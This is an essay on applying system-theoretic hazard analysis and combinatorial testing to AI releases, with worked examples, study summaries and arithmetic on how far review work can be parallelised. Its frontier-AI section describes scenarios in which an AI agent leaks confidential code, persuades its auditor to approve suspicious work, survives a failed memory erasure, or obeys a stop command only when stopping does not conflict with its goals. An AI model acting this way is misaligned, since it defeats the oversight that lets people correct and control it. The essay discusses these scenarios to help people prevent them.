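| Release committee | Approve an update, limit it to a trial, or withdraw it | A report on each change tested alone; ratings and daily use after release |
| Development teams | Change how the assistant learns or remembers | Tests of their own change |
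| Operations team | Put a version into service or restore an old one | Which version is running and whether the servers are working |

One problem is that the committee decides whether to release the combined version but receives no information about it until the public is using it. Users' complaints go to support staff, who do not report to the committee.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in particular circumstances. Leveson and Thomas define four ways a control action can be unsafe.

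| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The committee does not withdraw an update that is encouraging harmful plans |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | The committee approves an update whose combined changes make the assistant encourage harmful plans |
| The controller gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee withdraws a harmful update a week after the first complaints |
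| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The committee ends a limited trial before the assistant has remembered enough to affect its answers |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because approving an update is not dangerous in itself. The analysts also list an action even if a safeguard exists. They have to keep the unsafe approval on the list even though the committee could withdraw the update later, because the withdrawal might fail too.

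In the fourth step, analysts trace how each unsafe action could come about. For the unsafe approval, one scenario is that both reports are accurate and both changes pass. The committee concludes that the update is safe, but nobody has produced the information it needs. In another, someone does test the combined version, and an engineer then adds a late correction that alters it. One requirement deals with both scenarios:

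- The operations team must not release a version until the committee has seen test results for that exact version. The tests must use long conversations with memory switched on, and must compare how often the new and current versions encourage harmful plans.

For the missing withdrawal, suppose users enjoy the encouragement. Ratings and daily use rise, so the committee thinks the update is a success, while the complaints stay with the support staff. This leads to a different requirement:

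- Support staff must pass any report of dangerous encouragement to a committee member on call within an hour. That member must have the authority to withdraw the update alone, whatever the ratings show.

Analysts must also ask why a correct command might not be carried out. The committee might order a withdrawal, only for the operations team to find that the old version cannot read memories saved by the new one. The memory team has tested its feature and the operations team has practised restoring old versions, but neither has tried the two together. This is an interaction hazard in the strict sense, and it gives a third requirement:

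- Before each release, the operations team must restore the old version on a copy of the live system that contains memories saved by the new version.

### Applications to frontier AI

Three recent studies apply Leveson's ideas to advanced AI, and all three find reasons why people might not stop a system in time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential code. Security staff could detect an attempt but delay the shutdown because managers want the research finished. The agent could also persuade the person who audits its work to approve something suspicious, if it has a way to influence the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion. Or a command to erase the agent's memory could fail without anyone noticing, because the system does not confirm erasures.

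Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case and found factors that the sketch had not made explicit. This is weaker evidence for STPA than it sounds, since the sketch was never meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might find the same factors. Mylius illustrated the method on only one of 18 hazards, and did not cover the work done before deployment or apply the method to a real company's system.

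In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they found that a safety team could correctly order a shutdown but do so too late, because a warning was waiting in a queue or approval was slow.

The second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used to find gaps in a plan before a detailed design exists. Applying it to companies' published policies and the relevant laws revealed about 50 places where they were incomplete or inconsistent. Four important tasks had no named owner. One of these was pausing or restricting a deployment, although the documents did name someone who could expand one.

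The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with ordinary variations in how people work. Staff might grant more exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that rarely catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken protections that should back one another up. Carlucci and colleagues consider this a different kind of finding from those of STPA because the danger can build up without any single control failing.

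Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would have revealed none of these problems. Kroll and colleagues likewise treat good scores for fairness, robustness or alignment as checks of one component. But Carlucci and colleagues had no data on how staff actually work, so they could not check whether the problems occur. A task with no owner in public documents may well have one inside the company. The three methods also addressed different questions, so the study does not show which is best.

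The study with the narrowest scope is *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025). They analysed a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI, and produced a table of prompts for other analysts to use in the last two steps of STPA. One prompt is that an AI may obey a command to stop only when stopping does not interfere with its goals. Others concern AI that works faster than its supervisors can follow.

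Barrett and colleagues left out groups of AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, and detailed analysis of the managers and regulators above the supervisors. They did not compare their framework with any other, so nobody knows whether the prompts help analysts find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. In 2026, Leveson is more cautious, at least about HAZOP, saying there have been very few scientific comparisons with it.

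The one she rates most highly, from 2022, concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, experienced HAZOP analysts produced 436 recommendations. They missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another part of the plant shut down, and that omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA using only information available before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. It identified the causes of the fire and the right corrections, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

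This result is impressive, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed a hazard, so HAZOP could at best tie with STPA on that hazard. In a fairer test, researchers would choose plants without regard to their accident history and also count how many of each team's recommendations were useless.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) avoided that bias in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system.

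| Method | Average share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but was still slightly more productive per minute than FMEA:

STPA: 44.3 / 116 ≈ 0.38 percentage points per minute

FMEA: 32.6 / 94 ≈ 0.35 percentage points per minute

The shares add up to 100 per cent because they are calculated from what the students wrote down, not from everything a perfect analysis would contain. The experiment consisted of only nine group analyses and did not test whether the extra requirements would have prevented accidents.

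Experience with STPA in industry is also encouraging. In slides on underwater oil and gas equipment, Kim describes an American missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. Japan's space agency used STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found every hazard in the earlier fault tree analysis, as well as new ones. Teikari, who reviewed methods for the control systems of nuclear plants, reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that older methods had missed. Successes may be published more often than cases where STPA added nothing, but these come from several industries and make it hard to dismiss STPA as a relabelling of older methods.

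### Judgement, probability and time

The results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. In the example above, an analyst who left out the support staff might never have noticed that complaints did not reach the committee. Thomas (2025) reports in *Developing STPA Scenarios* that a more formal procedure for the fourth step makes results more repeatable and often reveals unknown flaws, though it takes longer to teach. Having two teams draw the system independently would also help, because they could then investigate every difference between their drawings.

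STPA also gives no probabilities. Analysts can rank requirements by the severity of the losses they would prevent, since each requirement traces back to a loss, but a company that can afford only five of 20 requirements also wants to know which dangers are likely. For loss of control over AI, Carlucci and colleagues argue that any probability estimate would be misleading, because no catastrophe has happened to learn from and tests of models' tendencies are immature. That seems right for now. Where good data exist, as they did for Challenger's O-rings, engineers should also calculate the risk.

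The time required is a smaller problem than it first appears. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. They judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents, although hindsight makes that judgment easier. A company that updates its model every few weeks could not repeat the whole analysis each time, but analysts could reuse most of the drawing because the committees, teams and channels in it change more slowly than the model. They could also have language models suggest scenarios, as Carlucci and colleagues did, although that may skew which dangers people consider.

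The analysis can still miss an interaction that nobody imagines. Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe action are provably complete, but analysts have to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. The drawing also does not normally record physical distances, so it would not have shown the 75-foot gap between aircraft at Reagan National. However, inaccurate sensors, such as the Black Hawk's altimeter, are a standard consideration in the fourth step.

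An STPA diagram of an AI system shows the model as a single box, so its main omission is what happens inside the model. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as one component hides the many parts and human choices that went into it. For example, if two reward signals are harmless separately but encourage flattery together, they interact inside the model, where the diagram doesn't show it. STPA can lead a company to test the combined model, but the company can't use it to predict what the test will find.

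### Safety cases

Analysts using STPA look for ways a system could be unsafe, whereas people writing a safety case argue that it is safe enough for a particular use. They divide that claim into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. Specialists can supply the evidence, but the writers have to explain how the specialists' results fit together. For example, they could put the claim that a model's logs are clean next to the claim that its monitors are reliable, and make someone responsible for both.

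If the claim that the update is safe rested only on separate claims that the reward change and the memory change are each safe, the argument would repeat the committee's mistake in a more formal document. It would also have to include the claim that the changes are safe together, supported by evidence from the combined version.

Mylius proposes using STPA to divide the safety argument by hazard instead of by part. The main claim, that the system is safe to deploy, rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those rest on claims that it has prevented each hazard that could lead to the loss. The argument then goes through the unsafe control actions and their scenarios to the evidence that a specific safeguard works. In the example, the claim that the company can withdraw a harmful update would rest partly on the operations team's test with new memories. If the memory team later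 changed how it stored memories, the company could see which claim needed new evidence.

A safety case written without a search for hazards can end up only offering reassurance. Leveson cites a British Nimrod military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the people responsible for assuring its safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe rather than on identifying what might make it unsafe. AI companies face the same temptation when the people who write a safety case also want to release the model, so a separate team should do the hazard analysis and be free to add claims that the safety case's writers must answer.

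## How many interactions there are and how far checking them can be shared out

Hiring more analysts speeds up the specialist reviews in a hazard analysis, because twelve people can examine twelve parts at the same time. Checking combinations of parts is harder to speed up, partly because the combinations far outnumber the parts and partly because someone has to put the results together. A hundred people can divide ten thousand independent checks among themselves, but some judgements require one person to have all the facts in mind.

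### Counting the combinations

Each of n parts can combine with n − 1 others. That counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Larger groups follow the same pattern. For twelve parts:

pairs: (12 × 11) / 2 = 66

triples: (12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2) = 220

groups of four: (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (4 × 3 × 2) = 495

Twenty-four parts form 276 pairs, 2,024 triples and 10,626 groups of four. Even if the company hires one reviewer for every new part, each reviewer's share of the pairs rises from 5.5 to 11.5 as the number of parts grows from 12 to 24.

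These counts overstate the work, because most pairs of parts barely affect each other. The engineers who mapped the PW4098 jet engine listed 569 dependencies among its 54 components, about a fifth of the 2,862 possible (54 × 53). A single test of an assembled system also exercises many combinations at once, and most software failures need only a few conditions to coincide.

### How many conditions a failure needs

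Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold together before a program failed. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when it is set to both high power and 20 minutes, the failure requires two conditions. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA scientific data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) presented six sets of results together in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for the American standards agency NIST. The table gives the share of failures that required no more than a given number of conditions.

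| Software | One | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No failure required a combination of more than six conditions. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught between 53 and 97 per cent of the failures, which may be good enough for a word processor but not for a reactor. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, but the other faults were real.

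The medical figures may understate how many conditions combine to cause a failure. They come from 109 of 342 recalls, because the other records lacked enough detail, and the failures that investigators could explain were probably the simpler ones. The browser and server figures may overstate the number of conditions, since the researchers counted a condition when they could not tell whether it mattered. Kuhn and colleagues also describe tests of planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of some kinds of planning error, but only about half the faults in the software's engine and interfaces.

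### Covering every pair with a few tests

A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every combination of a given size appears at least once. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings for three switches:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both off, both on, and each one on without the other. The saving grows quickly with the number of switches. Twelve switches have 4,096 possible settings. Their 66 pairs have four possibilities each, or 264 in total, and every test covers 66 of them. Four tests would be enough if none overlapped, but it takes seven (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011, *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*). Fifteen tests cover every triple, and 24 cover every group of four.

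An AI company with twelve proposed changes could therefore test every pair of changes, both together and apart, by building seven versions of its product. This takes few resources if engineers can switch the changes on and off in ordinary software, but many if each version needs its own training run.

Testers still have to know what a correct result looks like and check for it. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not check for flattery. Testers must also have listed the condition that matters. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, expect the method to find even elusive bugs if the indirect factors behind them are present during the test. An array without "idle for more than an hour" would have missed the Claude Code fault however many combinations it covered.

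### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon gave a broader reason to expect few important interactions. He imagined a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. The whole building takes days to even out. Over a short period, someone studying one room can ignore the others. Over a longer one, they need only the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

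Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable" and thought they were common in nature and society, because complex things form much faster from stable pieces. He illustrated how much work the separation saves with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average to open it, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Specialist review also relies on being able to check each part separately. A reviewer can approve a valve without testing it against every state of the rest of the plant only if those states don't affect whether the valve is good.

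Simon noted that people may find the world decomposable partly because they fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. He also described an exception in the economy, where household consumption has strong links to most industries. A language model that serves every feature of a product can link those features in a similar way. If two teams' features add text to the same conversation, each team's text can change how the model handles the other's, even if the teams never planned a connection.

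Tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, also weakens Simon's reassurance because it shortens the period in which people can treat each part alone, which was a matter of minutes at Three Mile Island.

### Why AI models are a harder case

*TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this is true of ordinary software because few decisions in its code depend on many variables at once. A neural network does not work through separate decisions in this way, so their explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern inside one. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that testing combinations of a network's internal units may require substantial resources for large models, so it is not an easy substitute.

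An experiment on AI models that answer questions about pictures shows how many problems can remain. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions, changing the picture, the wording or both. They used 20 picture changes and 20 wording changes, which made 40 single changes and 400 combinations. One model still answered "black" when they slightly blurred the picture or replaced some letters in the question with similar-looking characters, but answered "brown" when they did both.

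For the two Qwen models tested, 26 to 29 per cent of the questions that survived each change on its own failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average score would have looked excellent. Sets of 25 tests designed to cover every pair of factors found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. One reason is that a failure could depend on four factors: the type and strength of the change to the picture, and the type and strength of the change to the wording. Testing the harshest combinations first found 65 to 68 per cent, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 per cent. The models were fairly small and the errors harmless, but the results are a strong reason not to treat a set of pairwise tests as proof that an AI system is safe.

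### Amdahl's law

Even if reviewers know which combinations to check, they may not be able to divide all the work. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about machines with many processors. He estimated that 40 per cent of a computer's instructions went on managing data, which it had to do in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but adding processors would still make the whole job only five to seven times faster. His article contained no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual form, which for n reviewers is:

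speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that nobody can divide. Imagine a review that would take one person 100 days, of which 20 are indivisible, so that s is 20 per cent:

10 reviewers: 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast, or 28 days

100 reviewers: 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) ≈ 4.8 times as fast, or about 21 days

any number of reviewers: less than 1 / 0.2 = 5 times as fast, or more than 20 days

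The 20 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 5 per cent, the limit would be 20 times. Integration work can be partly divided, because different people can check different pairs. The parts that are harder to divide are probably listing the interfaces before the checks begin, reconciling conflicting findings, and deciding whether the whole system is safe enough. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people working with AI, treating the decisions that need human judgement as the indivisible part. That is also a simplified model, not a measurement.

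A company could estimate s by timing reviews of similar systems by teams of different sizes. Lecture slides from HPI, a German computing institute, give a formula that Karp and Flatt published in 1990:

s = (1/speed-up − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

If one reviewer takes 100 days and ten take 30, s is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 22 per cent. If twenty reviewers take 28 days, s is (0.28 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 24 per cent. A rise in the estimate as the team grows is a sign that coordination is taking up more of the time.

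Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually attempt bigger problems. His laboratory had achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by enlarging the part of each problem that the processors could share. Extra reviewers can likewise test more thoroughly in the same time, but this does not bring the release date forward. Gustafson's argument also requires the part that cannot be shared to stay about the same size as the problem grows, whereas more thorough tests give the person who combines the results more to read.

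### The cost of communication

Amdahl's formula assumes that coordinating extra workers takes no time. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing software projects, Fred Brooks argued that it takes a good deal, because new people need training and everyone has to talk to everyone whose work affects theirs. If all n people must talk to one another, there are n(n − 1)/2 conversations, the same as the number of pairs among n parts. Brooks concluded, admitting that he was oversimplifying, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

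To see the effect on the 100-day review, suppose every reviewer must spend half a day with each of the others. Different pairs can meet at the same time, but each person can hold only one conversation at a time, so the meetings take at least (n − 1)/2 days:

time in days = 20 + 80/n + (n − 1)/2

Ten reviewers now need 32.5 days and a hundred need about 70. The fastest team has about 13 people, and anyone hired after that slows the review. Real teams avoid some of this delay by talking only to colleagues whose parts affect theirs. That saves time if they know which parts those are, but the jet-engine teams did not always know.

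### Whether integration limits the pace of AI development

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. If AI speeds up development ten times and integration review only 3.6 times, companies must let finished work wait, review it less thoroughly or find a better way to review it. Integration can therefore limit how fast development can safely go, but companies can raise that limit by reducing the indivisible work, the number of interactions, or the harm a missed interaction does before someone notices. Amdahl remarked that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another.

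AI reviewers that can read more at once are the most direct answer to Amdahl and Brooks, because a single reader of all the material needs no meetings to combine it. In the back-test, Claude found the Claude Code fault once it had the additional code, which suggests that this can work. Such reviewers would spare people much of the reading and prevent some of the failures to pool evidence. Someone would still have to choose the material, supply facts that nobody has written down and decide how far to trust the answer. AI also creates more to review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a CodeRabbit study of 470 code changes, in which changes written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people alone. As Osmani warns, CodeRabbit sells review tools, so it has an interest in the result.

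A company could instead commission several independent integration reviews of the same system. This makes the outcome less dependent on one team's blind spots, but it does not save time, since each team has to examine the whole. The gain also depends on how independent the teams are. If each team misses 40 per cent of hazards and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that three teams all miss the same one is:

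0.4³ ≈ 6 per cent

Now suppose a quarter of hazards depend on a fact that no team receives, and that each team misses 20 per cent of the rest. One team still misses 40 per cent overall, but all three miss:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ ≈ 26 per cent

Extra teams therefore help much more if each can look for its own evidence and talk to different staff.

Simpler interfaces reduce the number of interactions to check. If engineers arrange twelve parts in three groups of four, and let each pair of groups communicate through only one connection, there are 3 × 6 = 18 pairs within the groups and three connections between them, a total of 21 instead of 66. Removing a connection can also prevent a hazard that nobody has identified. In the invented release meeting example, requiring staff to approve every reply would have stopped the leak of customer records even if no reviewer had put the three facts together.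 However, such restrictions make the product do less or work more slowly. Reviewers also have to confirm that the barriers work and look for unintended connections, such as a model that all three groups share.

Staged release loosens the coupling between a mistake and its consequences. A company gives the new version to a few users, watches what happens and keeps the old version ready. This limits how many people a missed interaction can harm, and it can reveal combinations that no tester thought of. It may still miss rare problems. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Problems that take a month to develop need a month-long trial, however many reviewers are watching, so staged release can add to the indivisible time. It also offers little protection against irreversible harm, such as the theft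 of a model or the spread of instructions for a weapon. For such harm, the integration review has to come before the first user gets access, and before the company's own staff do if the model could cause the harm from inside the company.
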